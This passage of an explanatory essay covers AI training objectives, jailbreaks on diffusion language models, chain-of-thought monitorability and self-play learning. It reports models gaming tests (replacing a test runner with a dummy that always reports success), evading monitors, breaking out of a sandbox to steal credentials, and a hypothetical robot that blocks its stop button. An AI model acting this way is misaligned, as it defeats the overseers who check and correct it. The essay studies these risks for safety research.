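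Their remedy, A2D, uses the way diffusion models learn. They took harmful answers, blanked out random tokens, and trained the model to put an end-of-text marker in every blank. With safe answers, the model still learned to restore the original words. This taught it to stop when it encountered harmful content, at any position and any stage of writing. On LLaDA, the success rate of the partly-finished-text attack fell from 83% to 1.3%, and the average over five kinds of attack fell from 60% to 7%. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but the model complied with fewer long, harmless requests that looked dangerous (47%, down from 56%). The probability of the end-of-text marker can also be used to detect harmful content during writing, a signal that a left-to-right model trained only to open with an apology doesn't provide.

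In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of when text is fixed from the effect of where it appears. They inserted a short refusal into the blank answer before the model began to write. The version of LLaDA without safety training gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful prompts. The rate fell to 8% with the refusal at the start of the answer, and to 42% with it three-quarters of the way through. A refusal fixed before writing begins can therefore reduce unsafe answers even when it appears late in the text, although its position still matters. In Dream, another diffusion model, the late refusal lowered the rate only from 66% to 60%. Dream may be a less clean test, because its developers started from the weights of a left-to-right model.

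The team also found that in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the model's top prediction for an early position, but the model wrote one in only 4%. These predictions lasted about 7 steps on average, compared with 21 in safe answers. The team's fix requires no training. When a refusal word stays probable enough for three steps in a row, the program writes it into the answer before the prediction can change. The gains were mostly modest. On one set of harmful prompts, Dream's rate of unsafe answers fell from 10% to about 5% and LLaDA's from 29% to 23%, while performance in mathematics barely fell.

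Both teams tested the same attack on the safety-trained LLaDA with the same prompts, but before any fix, one measured a success rate of 82% and the other 9%. The success rate can depend on the length of the answers and the program that judges them, so only comparisons within a paper are very informative.

Together, the experiments suggest that alignment is shallow because early decisions constrain later ones, and that left-to-right writing is one case of this. If so, the weakness should carry over to any design that builds its answers in stages. Existing defences that guard the opening words would not, so developers would have to work out which decisions the new design makes first.

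### Why reading a model's reasoning depends on its design

Developers check a model for misbehaviour partly by having another model read its chain of thought. This works best if the model being checked can't do its hard thinking anywhere else, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that transformers largely meet that condition. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never back down. After the top layer, the model can only continue a line of thought by writing a token and reading it back in at the bottom layer. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

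Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a measurement. They break the computation into elementary operations, mark the points that a person could read, and find the longest path between readable points. To avoid counting needless steps, they define the depth by the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same thing. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they put an upper bound on it of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps. Other designs behave very differently, as their formulas show for a network with L layers and D numbers per token:

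| Design | How the longest unreadable path grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| General recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning for N steps | N × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept between uses | No limit in these terms |

A thousand steps of latent reasoning would thus allow about a thousand times as much unread sequential thought as a single written token does.

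Mamba is recurrent, but it belongs nearer the first row than the second. The factors in its update depend on the input and not on the previous state, so a computer can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and reach the final state in about log T rounds. The same property lets engineers train it on many tokens at once. Older recurrent networks were hard to scale largely because they had to process tokens one after another. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes how the architectures that scale best on modern hardware work in parallel, so they can't freely add sequential steps inside the network when a problem needs them. A written trace can be as long as the problem requires. Developers have therefore had a commercial reason, apart from safety, to keep their models thinking in text.

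Developers also have a commercial reason to stop having models write out their reasoning, because reasoning inside the network can take fewer steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats a problem as a graph of small calculations. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions arranged in three layers. Written reasoning does these additions one by one, in about seven steps, whereas a looped network can do all the additions in a layer at once and finish in three steps.

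Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a test case. It has the same underlying transformer as one of the Gemma 4 models but refines a block of tokens over up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes along the draft and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends many candidate words. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of its Gemma counterpart if those lists are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if a person can read them. So they limited each blend to the few words with a probability above 3%. Performance on mathematics, science and coding didn't suffer, and over 85% of the remaining words were guesses at the final text, or close to such guesses. Monitors could also infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's written output as from Gemma's.

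Even when a model's drafts are readable, its argument may still be hard to follow. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer first. It drafted the answer 9, filled in its reasoning further down, then changed the answer to 8. In another case, it had to continue a number sequence while replacing certain 3s with the word "Gold". It wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the final answer did not show a number that the calculation needed. Engels and colleagues warn that their reassuring results rely on particular design choices, including one that pulls the hidden lists towards real words, and that heavy training on rewards might undo them.

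This became an issue for the leading models in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used recurrent depth. Fortune (2026) described the alarm among safety researchers. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, thought Astra could apparently solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is far from what the third row of the table describes. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka added that looping layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also need to write less down. However, OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when told to try, so a modest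 depth doesn't guarantee that monitoring works.

If developers move to latent reasoning, researchers will still have some ways to inspect it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes methods that translate hidden states into words, including a decoder trained alongside the model. Another method has partly recovered the intermediate results of hidden arithmetic. These techniques are at an early stage, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning until such tools reveal about as much as written reasoning does.

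Unusually, people can judge much of this from the design alone. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) proposes rules for what counts as readable that anyone with the plans could apply before training starts. Roughly, an output counts if the model learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material, and nobody has added new meanings to it or passed gradients back through it. By this standard, the opaque serial depth of open models has grown slowly and mostly in line with their number of layers, while some proposed latent designs would increase it enormously. By design, the measure doesn't account for ordinary later training, even training that makes a model's written reasoning illegible, so it can show that a new architecture no longer has to think in text, but not that a model's text has stopped making sense.

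## What would a different training objective change?

The same transformer can learn to continue documents, earn rewards or predict what a camera will record next, depending on its training objective. Developers train present models first on prediction and then on reward, so researchers can compare a single model before and after the switch.

### What each objective rewards

Pretraining uses next-token prediction, as in the "emma" example. The loss is the average of −log p(token | earlier tokens), and it is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people continued such a passage in each way. Truth and usefulness affect the loss only through their effect on what people wrote. If most answers to a riddle on a forum are wrong, a network trained on that forum has the lowest loss when it gives wrong answers equally often.

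Reward training replaces the human text with a score. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) sets out the version that most developers use. The model receives a prompt x and writes an answer y, and a scorer returns a number r(x, y). Training raises

J = average of r(x, y), over prompts x and the model's own answers y

The scorer can be the network that predicts people's verdicts or the program that checks answers. J has no term for how a person would have answered.

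Developers usually add something that does. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), current methods differ mainly in how they obtain and optimise rewards, and all of them limit how far the model may drift from its pretrained version. One way is to subtract β × KL from J, where KL measures the distance between the two models' probabilities and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this combined objective has a simple form:

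new probability of y ∝ pretrained probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose we reward Karpathy's name generator with 1 point for any six-letter name, with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its original distribution. A fifth of its names already have six letters. With β = 1, each six-letter name becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, and their share rises to 40%. With β = 0.1, it rises to nearly 100%. In both cases "vialan" remains as many times more likely than "xxxxxx" as it was before, because the two get the same reward. Training only changes the relative frequency of names the generator was already likely to produce. Without the penalty, a generator that wrote "xxxxxx" every time would get a perfect score.

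Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer, proposed a different kind of prediction in 2022. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network sees one part of a video, x, and predicts a learned summary of another part, y:

L = ‖Predict(Encode(x), z) − Encode(y)‖²

Encode summarizes an observation as a list of numbers, and z supplies extra information, such as what a robot did between x and y. Because the loss compares summaries rather than pixels, a network trained on street video can discard the fluttering of leaves, which it could never predict, and still track the cars. If Encode returned the same list for every input, the loss would be zero and the network would have learned nothing, so training also needs a way to prevent this, such as a penalty when summaries vary too little. Despite the name, the objective is most of what is new, since Encode and Predict can both be transformers.

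### Imitating and planning

A base model acts by writing what a person would probably have written. A JEPA network only forecasts, so engineers have to add a planner to get any behaviour from it. The planner searches for the actions with the best forecast:

choose actions a₁, …, a_T to minimise the sum of C(predicted state at each step)

C is a cost function. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the same planner can work with either.

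A warehouse robot might be built to choose the plan with the highest average score, with 10 points for delivering a box. If a person nearby has a stop button and would press it in one run out of five, setting off without interfering is worth 8 points on average. If the robot can block the button first and loses only 0.1 points by doing so, the delivery is worth 9.9, so the robot will block it, even though nobody trained it to resist being stopped. A robot trained to imitate warehouse workers would leave the button alone because the workers did. The first robot's designers could add a penalty for blocking the button, but they would have to anticipate this and every other way of keeping the person from pressing it.

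Real systems mix the two. A language model can write out a plan, and reward training favours the plans that work.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a successor he calls brain-like AGI. It would use the same learning methods that let people invent science and run companies, which Byrnes takes to be a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns how the world works, plans with that knowledge, and learns from rewards which outcomes to aim for. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) and the shorter *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence; Byrnes, 2026) present roughly the following argument.

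1. Skilled behaviour is never luck. Only two explanations for it work in practice: the system imitates skilled people, or it selects actions for their consequences.
2. Present models get nearly all their ability from imitation. When people write "a" in some context, pretraining turns that observation directly into a tendency to write "a" there. Human habits and motives come along, because they lie behind the text.
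3. A brain-like system would have no such mechanism. By watching a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing gets you ice cream, but it would queue only if it already had a use for ice cream. Its ability and its aims would both come from rewards.
4. Planning and reward learning favour whatever raises the score, including lies and force, unless designers find a way to prevent this. Nobody has found one yet.
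5. The mildness of present models is therefore evidence about systems that imitate, and says very little about a brain-like successor.

This argument applies the dependency test to conduct. Models behave decently because they imitate mostly decent people, and the successor does not learn by imitation. The fifth step, that chatbots are poor evidence about reward learners, doesn't depend on the fourth, so someone who thinks reward learners could turn out pleasant can still accept it.

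Byrnes supports the second step with what he admits are rough guesses of the chance that a model produces a correct proof of a hard theorem. The chance might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after human feedback and 30% after training on checkable problems. Pretraining therefore doubles the chance about 156 times, and all later training doubles it about 8 times. By this measure pretraining supplies 95% of the improvement, a little less than the 99% he states. He also cites work in which a pretrained model, given a thousand attempts, usually finds the answers that a reward-trained model finds in one attempt, a gain of only about ten doublings. The experiment that doubled a model's mathematics score by training on a single problem also supports his view.

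Doublings measure ability better than conduct. Writing a proof requires getting hundreds of choices right, while keeping or breaking a promise is a single choice between two fluent sentences, which a few doublings can settle. Reward training could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still determine how it treats people.

### Three replies

Developers increasingly rely on reward training to make present models, and one of Byrnes's readers objected that papers playing down its role may soon be out of date. Byrnes accepts that this could happen and thinks it would be bad news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 ways a pretrained model might behave are nice and stay nice, 3 are nice until betrayal is advantageous, and 37 are rude or incoherent. Human feedback removes the 37 but not the 3, which look the same as the 60 in training, so the ratio of lasting niceness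 to eventual betrayal stays at 20 to 1. Training on checkable tasks selects for success by any means, and Byrnes expects that to shift the ratio towards betrayal.

Byrnes therefore sees two possibilities. Language models may keep relying on imitation, in which case they never get far beyond what people already know and lose out to another method. Or developers may push them further by selecting for results, which brings in the same ruthlessness. Byrnes expects the first, but his argument still holds if he is wrong about that. The growth of reward training does change what we can infer, because the more of a present model's behaviour comes from rewards, the more it has in common with the system Byrnes fears. We could infer more about that system from a model that stayed mild after heavy reward training than from a mild chatbot from 2023.

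Another critic argued that developers could combine almost any new method with imitation, and would do so because it would make a half-finished version useful sooner. Byrnes replied by imagining a device in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she hears Bob say. The device would interfere with her learning. Being able to predict Bob is useful to her, but that is different from copying him. The critic was unconvinced, pointing out that language models improve at many kinds of tasks by training on other people's code. To the critic, what matters is whether human data helps at all, not whether it helps through the kind of copying that Alice's device would force.

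Byrnes also thinks the effect of imitation would wear off. A system that went on inventing new fields of knowledge would need some way to decide which ideas to keep, and if it kept the ones that got results, its pretrained habits would gradually lose their influence. A reader pointed out that people also keep what gets results, but mostly don't become ruthless because they have social instincts. The reader added that a model might pick up these instincts from human text and retain them. I find no decisive answer in Byrnes's replies. His case is strongest for a system that has worked for centuries without fresh human data, and much weaker for the first successors, which may have started as language models.

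Designers might also write a reward that makes the system kind. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle, which is one reason he is less pessimistic than some of his colleagues. He thinks human compassion comes from the brain's own reward system, and that the relevant part is equivalent to perhaps a few hundred lines of code or fewer. Evolution could shape our behaviour only indirectly, through such drives. Programmers will be able to write the drives themselves, but nobody knows what that code should be.

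Byrnes argues against training a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and using its verdicts as the reward, much as developers do with human feedback. A classifier can penalise only the harm it detects, so "do no harm" and "don't get caught" earn the same score. Byrnes also argues that human feedback works because developers optimise only lightly against the scorer. If they optimise a language model too hard, it prints something like "bean bean bean", which is useless but harmless. A brain-like system would have no pretrained behaviour to stay close to, so rewards would have to build all of its behaviour, and the optimisation would have to be strong. A capable planner that found a flaw in the classifier would exploit it competently. Byrnes is looking for rewards that depend on what the system is thinking as well as on what it does, but this research is unfinished.

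### Models before and after heavy reward training

Several recent experiments are relevant to the fourth step because they track a model's behavior during reward training. They don't perfectly isolate the effect of the objective, since reward training also changes the data source.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 did what its developers intended or whatever it believed the grader, the program that scores its answers, would reward. The study used early and late versions of o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Because the two usually coincide, the researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the roles reversed. They used training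 documents because models often recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

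The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A late model with the right beliefs about its grader looks more honest than an early one, so a test of honesty alone could have scored it higher. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also came to favour the grader's preferences over those of users or developers in trivial matters, such as the use of double quotation marks. Its choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, so it is unlikely that late models simply follow planted beliefs more readily. They may still have become better at reasoning about graders in general, since their abilities grew over the same period.

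Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) went further in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus also gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader seemed to favour it. Yet it appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, and the team found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Ordinary alignment tests detected little of its misalignment.

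A third experiment found narrower effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, in coding environments with many different loopholes. Both learned to cheat. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" first, and it discovered that it could replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Before and after training, both models scored close to zero on six tests of wider misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The one exception was that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, which it had also done before training. Even telling the models during training that cheating was evil, and rewarding them for it anyway, didn't produce wider misconduct.

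Anthropic's study of November 2025 found that models which learned to cheat also became deceptive and destructive in other ways. One difference between the studies is that Anthropic first trained its models on documents describing the cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such documents may lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. They also report that both of their models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. If they are right, some of the worst behaviour in these studies came from human text, where cheaters are often villains, and reward training only brought it out. A successor never trained on such text might not become malicious in that way, but it would also lack whatever kept Hacker-Opus decent when no grader was present.

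Yudelson and Ivanov's null result is limited because nearly all their environments involved software, and they think their training may have been too weak to produce a general drive for reward. Højmark and colleagues examined versions of GPT-OSS-120b that others had trained to cheat, and found that the average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

So the experiments support Byrnes on which way rewards push a model, but not yet on how far. Every model tested began with pretraining, so the experiments can't show what heavy reward training does to a system that starts without human-like habits. Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

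### LeCun's systems with built-in costs

LeCun wants to build the kind of system that Byrnes worries about, and argues that it would be safer than a language model. In his design, which he calls objective-driven AI, a world model trained with the JEPA method predicts the results of possible actions, and a planner picks the actions with the lowest cost. Engineers write one part of the cost and fix it permanently. The other part, the critic, is a network that learns to estimate how much of this fixed cost a situation will lead to later.

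Engineers have built simple versions of such systems, including Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025. It learned from over a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. To choose actions, it minimized only the distance between its summary of the predicted scene and its summary of a picture of the goal.

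LeCun claims that a system of this kind can act only by minimising its costs, so guardrails written into the costs would apply whatever a user asked for. For example, engineers might give a household robot a very high cost for moving its arm quickly while holding a knife near people. This would be an improvement on present models, in which a rule is only a tendency spread over billions of weights, and a clever prompt can sometimes override it. Engineers could also read the fixed costs and change one without retraining the world model. LeCun accepts that choosing good costs will be difficult, and expects engineers to improve them gradually, as they did with jet engines.

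Byrnes counts LeCun's proposal among those with an unsolved alignment problem, and several of the difficulties above apply to it. A guardrail checks only the system's forecast, so applying the knife rule requires a network that recognises people in predicted scenes. Such networks have the same weakness to unusual inputs as the image classifiers and go programs described earlier. A planner makes this worse because it searches through many plans. If the network misses one dangerous plan in 10,000 and the planner considers a million dangerous plans, about 100 will pass as safe, and the planner will choose one of them if it scores better than every plan that is actually safe.

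The critic raises a separate problem, because it learns from situations the system has already met, but the planner relies on it to judge plans that nobody has tried. Byrnes argues that if the system keeps learning, most of the critic's errors will be corrected, since the true cost arrives soon after the action. The exceptions are errors about actions that can't be undone, such as changing the cost function. Keeping the costs permanently fixed stops training from altering them, but the system could still change them by tampering with the computer that stores them. The designers would need to add a cost for tampering, and it would have to cover every way of doing it.

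## What would change if the data no longer came from people?

Reward training changes a model's objective and its data source together, so experiments on models like o3 can't isolate the effect of human data. Sorting training methods by both objective and data source makes the two easier to separate.

| | Prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human records | Pretraining on text | Reward training on tasks that people wrote |
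| Other data | Video world models, which predict what a camera will record next | AlphaZero, which plays board games against itself |

The rows overlap somewhat. In reward training, people still supply the tasks and the means of checking answers, but nothing else. People also chose where to point most of the cameras that recorded the video data. Synthetic text belongs in the top row because the models that wrote it had learned from human text.

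### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go programs come closest to an experiment that removes the human data and keeps the rest of the method. The first AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of expert players and then improved by playing against itself. A later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. The next year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which starts with random weights and never sees a human game. It is still a deep convolutional network that learns by gradient descent.

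The network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations of the game, favouring moves that look probable or have led to good positions. Early in a game, the share of simulations that start with each move becomes a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p. (Later on, all of π goes to the most-simulated move.) When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z. Training then lowers

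L = (z − v)² − (sum over moves of π × log p)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Suppose p gives a move 10%, but the program spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training pushes the 10% towards 50%, so the next search starts from a better guess. The network is therefore still learning by prediction, but it predicts the results of its own search, and those improve because the program keeps finding out who won.

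After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. This score exaggerates the effect of the data, because DeepMind had also improved the network. Silver and colleagues tested two of the improvements separately and found that each added about 600 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 97% of games. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm but began with human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. Master also used some hand-designed inputs, so even this match doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

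The team also trained an identical network only to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. The two networks are in opposite corners of the table, since one imitated people and the other learned to win games against itself, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the data or the objective made the difference.

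AlphaZero dropped the features that were specific to go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training it separately on go, chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, with almost the same settings for each. In chess, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, a champion program built on decades of human expertise. It won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, and won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo, the champion shogi program. It also rediscovered the 12 most common human chess openings.

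Programmers still gave AlphaZero the rules and a network that matched the board's grid. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, reached similar strength without being given the rules, by learning to predict what it needed to plan its moves. Self-play data also has gaps, which may be why KataGo was vulnerable to the ring attack. AlphaGo Zero learned only late in its training to handle ladders, a capturing sequence that people learn early.

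### Human concepts without human games

If networks represent human concepts only because they learn from human data, AlphaZero shouldn't represent any. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested this using chess concepts that programmers had already written as functions. Some came from Stockfish's scoring formula, such as king safety and mobility. The team wrote another 116, mostly for simpler features of a position. For each concept, at each layer and at many stages of training, they fitted a linear probe, which tries to reproduce the concept as a weighted sum of the network's activity:

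concept ≈ w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations in a layer, and w is a list of weights, most of which a penalty keeps at zero. The team kept the probe simple so that it could detect a concept in the network but not compute the concept itself. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They scored most of the graded concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

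Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps out of a million, a probe halfway up the network could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with r² above 0.75. The same kind of probe did very badly early in training, so the architecture alone can't explain the match, though it may explain some of the similarity between language models. Probes could read many concepts starting at around 32,000 steps, and the piece values that best explained AlphaZero's forecasts settled close to the ones people usually use. A second training run gave similar results.

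A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but the network might be using something else that usually accompanies the concept. The probe's largest errors suggest one such difference. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because its search handles it, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to do some of the looking ahead itself.

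AlphaZero also learned chess differently from how people did. Nearly all recorded human games before 1800 begin with the same move, and players later tried a wider range. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 legal first moves equal probability and gradually came to favor fewer of them.

### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

Probes can find only the concepts that people think to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They started with positions where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move, since these probably required knowledge that it had acquired late. For each position, they compared the network's activity along the continuation that AlphaZero preferred, z⁺, with its activity along those it rejected, z⁻. They then looked for the simplest list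 of weights v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Each v is a candidate concept without a name. The team trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept only concepts that this version didn't already apply but could learn to apply to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

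Four top grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so their combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. This is good evidence that people can learn something from AlphaZero's choices, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the team had extracted.

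The new concepts mostly combined familiar ideas in unusual ways. In one line, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop to get well-placed pieces against a weakened king, rather than to force a quick win. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as moving the king to safety early, that make them less likely to consider certain plans. AlphaZero also doesn't rush to win, because its training doesn't reward speed, while people often simplify a winning position to save energy and avoid mistakes.

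A successor trained without human data might share many of our concepts but attach different importance to them. If we used a probe to find a concept of human safety in such a system, we still wouldn't know how much the system would sacrifice for human safety.

### Learning from experience outside games

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI can learn mainly from its own actions in settings much wider than games, even though most human work lacks a game's exact rules and clear winner. They also say that the human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more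 by working with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously over months or years, and to get their rewards from measured results instead of experts' opinions of a plan. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust that network, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning. They also expect agents to find better ways of thinking than human language. They point out that an agent trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

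They accept that such agents may be harder to interpret and would give people fewer chances to intervene. They also see some safety advantages. One is that people could correct a bad reward gradually, before it did too much damage. This works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent doesn't prevent the correction. Another is that physical experiments take time, which could slow an AI's self-improvement. This limit is much weaker in programming and mathematics, where computers can check many results in seconds.

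Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried a version of self-play in programming. A single language model both invents tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The model sees two of these and must work out the third, except that when the program is missing it sees several examples of inputs and outputs along with a short description. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. If the model solves an invented task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for inventing it is

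1 − s, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The reward is 0.75 for a task the model solves in two of eight attempts, and zero for a task it always or never solves. This pushes the model towards tasks that are hard but possible.

The only example the team supplied was a program that returns its input. Training a coding model with 7 billion weights in this way raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best rival of the same size scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems that people had selected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although every training task was about code.

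Despite the "zero" in the name, the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, which is how it could write a working program. Its closest equivalent in go is AlphaGo Master, which began with human games and continued with self-play. The results also depended heavily on what the model had learned beforehand. The same method raised the score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights by only 3.2 points, and that model sometimes wrote reasoning the team found alarming.

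Removing the pretraining would be much harder in programming than in Go. Two Go players making random legal moves still finish a game, and one of them wins, so even the first game provides something to learn from. A network with random weights would hardly ever write a program that runs, so it would get almost no useful reward.

Investors are now paying for larger attempts. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and *Era of Experience* (2026) puts its first funding round at around a billion dollars. Others are backing companies that build world models. O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, describes several, including LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris and World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded in San Francisco. Supporters of world models argue that text teaches a system too little about space,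 movement and force, which a robot must understand to pick up a coffee mug.

Li distinguishes three kinds of world model. Renderers produce convincing pictures, simulators reproduce the physical structure of a scene, and planners predict what a robot should do. Renderers are the most commercially viable today, but Li doubts that robots can learn much from them, because a renderer can produce beautiful flames that are physically impossible. Training on video instead of text therefore doesn't guarantee that a system learns how the world works.

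### What human text provides

Human text makes a model's internal features easier to name. When a feature in a language model responds to certain passages, researchers can read those passages and guess what the feature represents. McGrath and colleagues had no such text for AlphaZero, but they could look for the concept of king safety because chess programmers had already defined it. A system that learned from the sensors in a chemical plant might have equally sensible concepts, but researchers would have fewer existing definitions to test.

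Readable reasoning depends even more on human text. A transformer's architecture forces its long reasoning into tokens, but we can understand those tokens only because the model learned to use them as people do. If a transformer were trained from random weights on rewards alone, nothing would push it to write English. AlphaProof is an intermediate case, because a computer can check every step of its formal proofs even when people find the approach strange.

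Models also learn unstated preferences from human text. If you ask a chatbot for the cheapest flight, it can infer that you don't want to spend 30 hours in an airport. A system without human text would have to learn this from your complaints or from an explicit reward, much as AlphaZero would need a reward for speed before it tried to win quickly. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that this experience includes people. A successor could learn what people want similarly, though if Byrnes is right, it might use this knowledge only to earn its own rewards.

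The change may be smaller if systems that face the same world develop similar representations whatever their data source, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts. AlphaZero is better evidence for this than most comparisons between language models, because it had no human games to copy. However, it had the same aim as human players, and its world was very small. Any chess player who badly undervalues the queen will lose games, so people and programs both learn to value it highly.

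Even copies of AlphaZero can favor different moves when a position has more than one good option. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random weights and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks put about 90% of their probability on one reply, and the other two put nearly as much on another. In chess theory, the two replies are considered about equally good.

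Facts about objects and forces resemble the value of a queen, because a system that gets them wrong will predict or act badly. Many human values are more like the choice between the two replies, since systems with very different aims can all have an accurate picture of the world. So findings about how models represent physical things should carry over to a successor without human data more often than findings about their honesty or kindness. Social concepts such as debts and promises are harder to classify, because they barely show up on video, but a system that did business with people would soon have to learn about them.

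## How can networks learn without backpropagation, and how far have such methods scaled?

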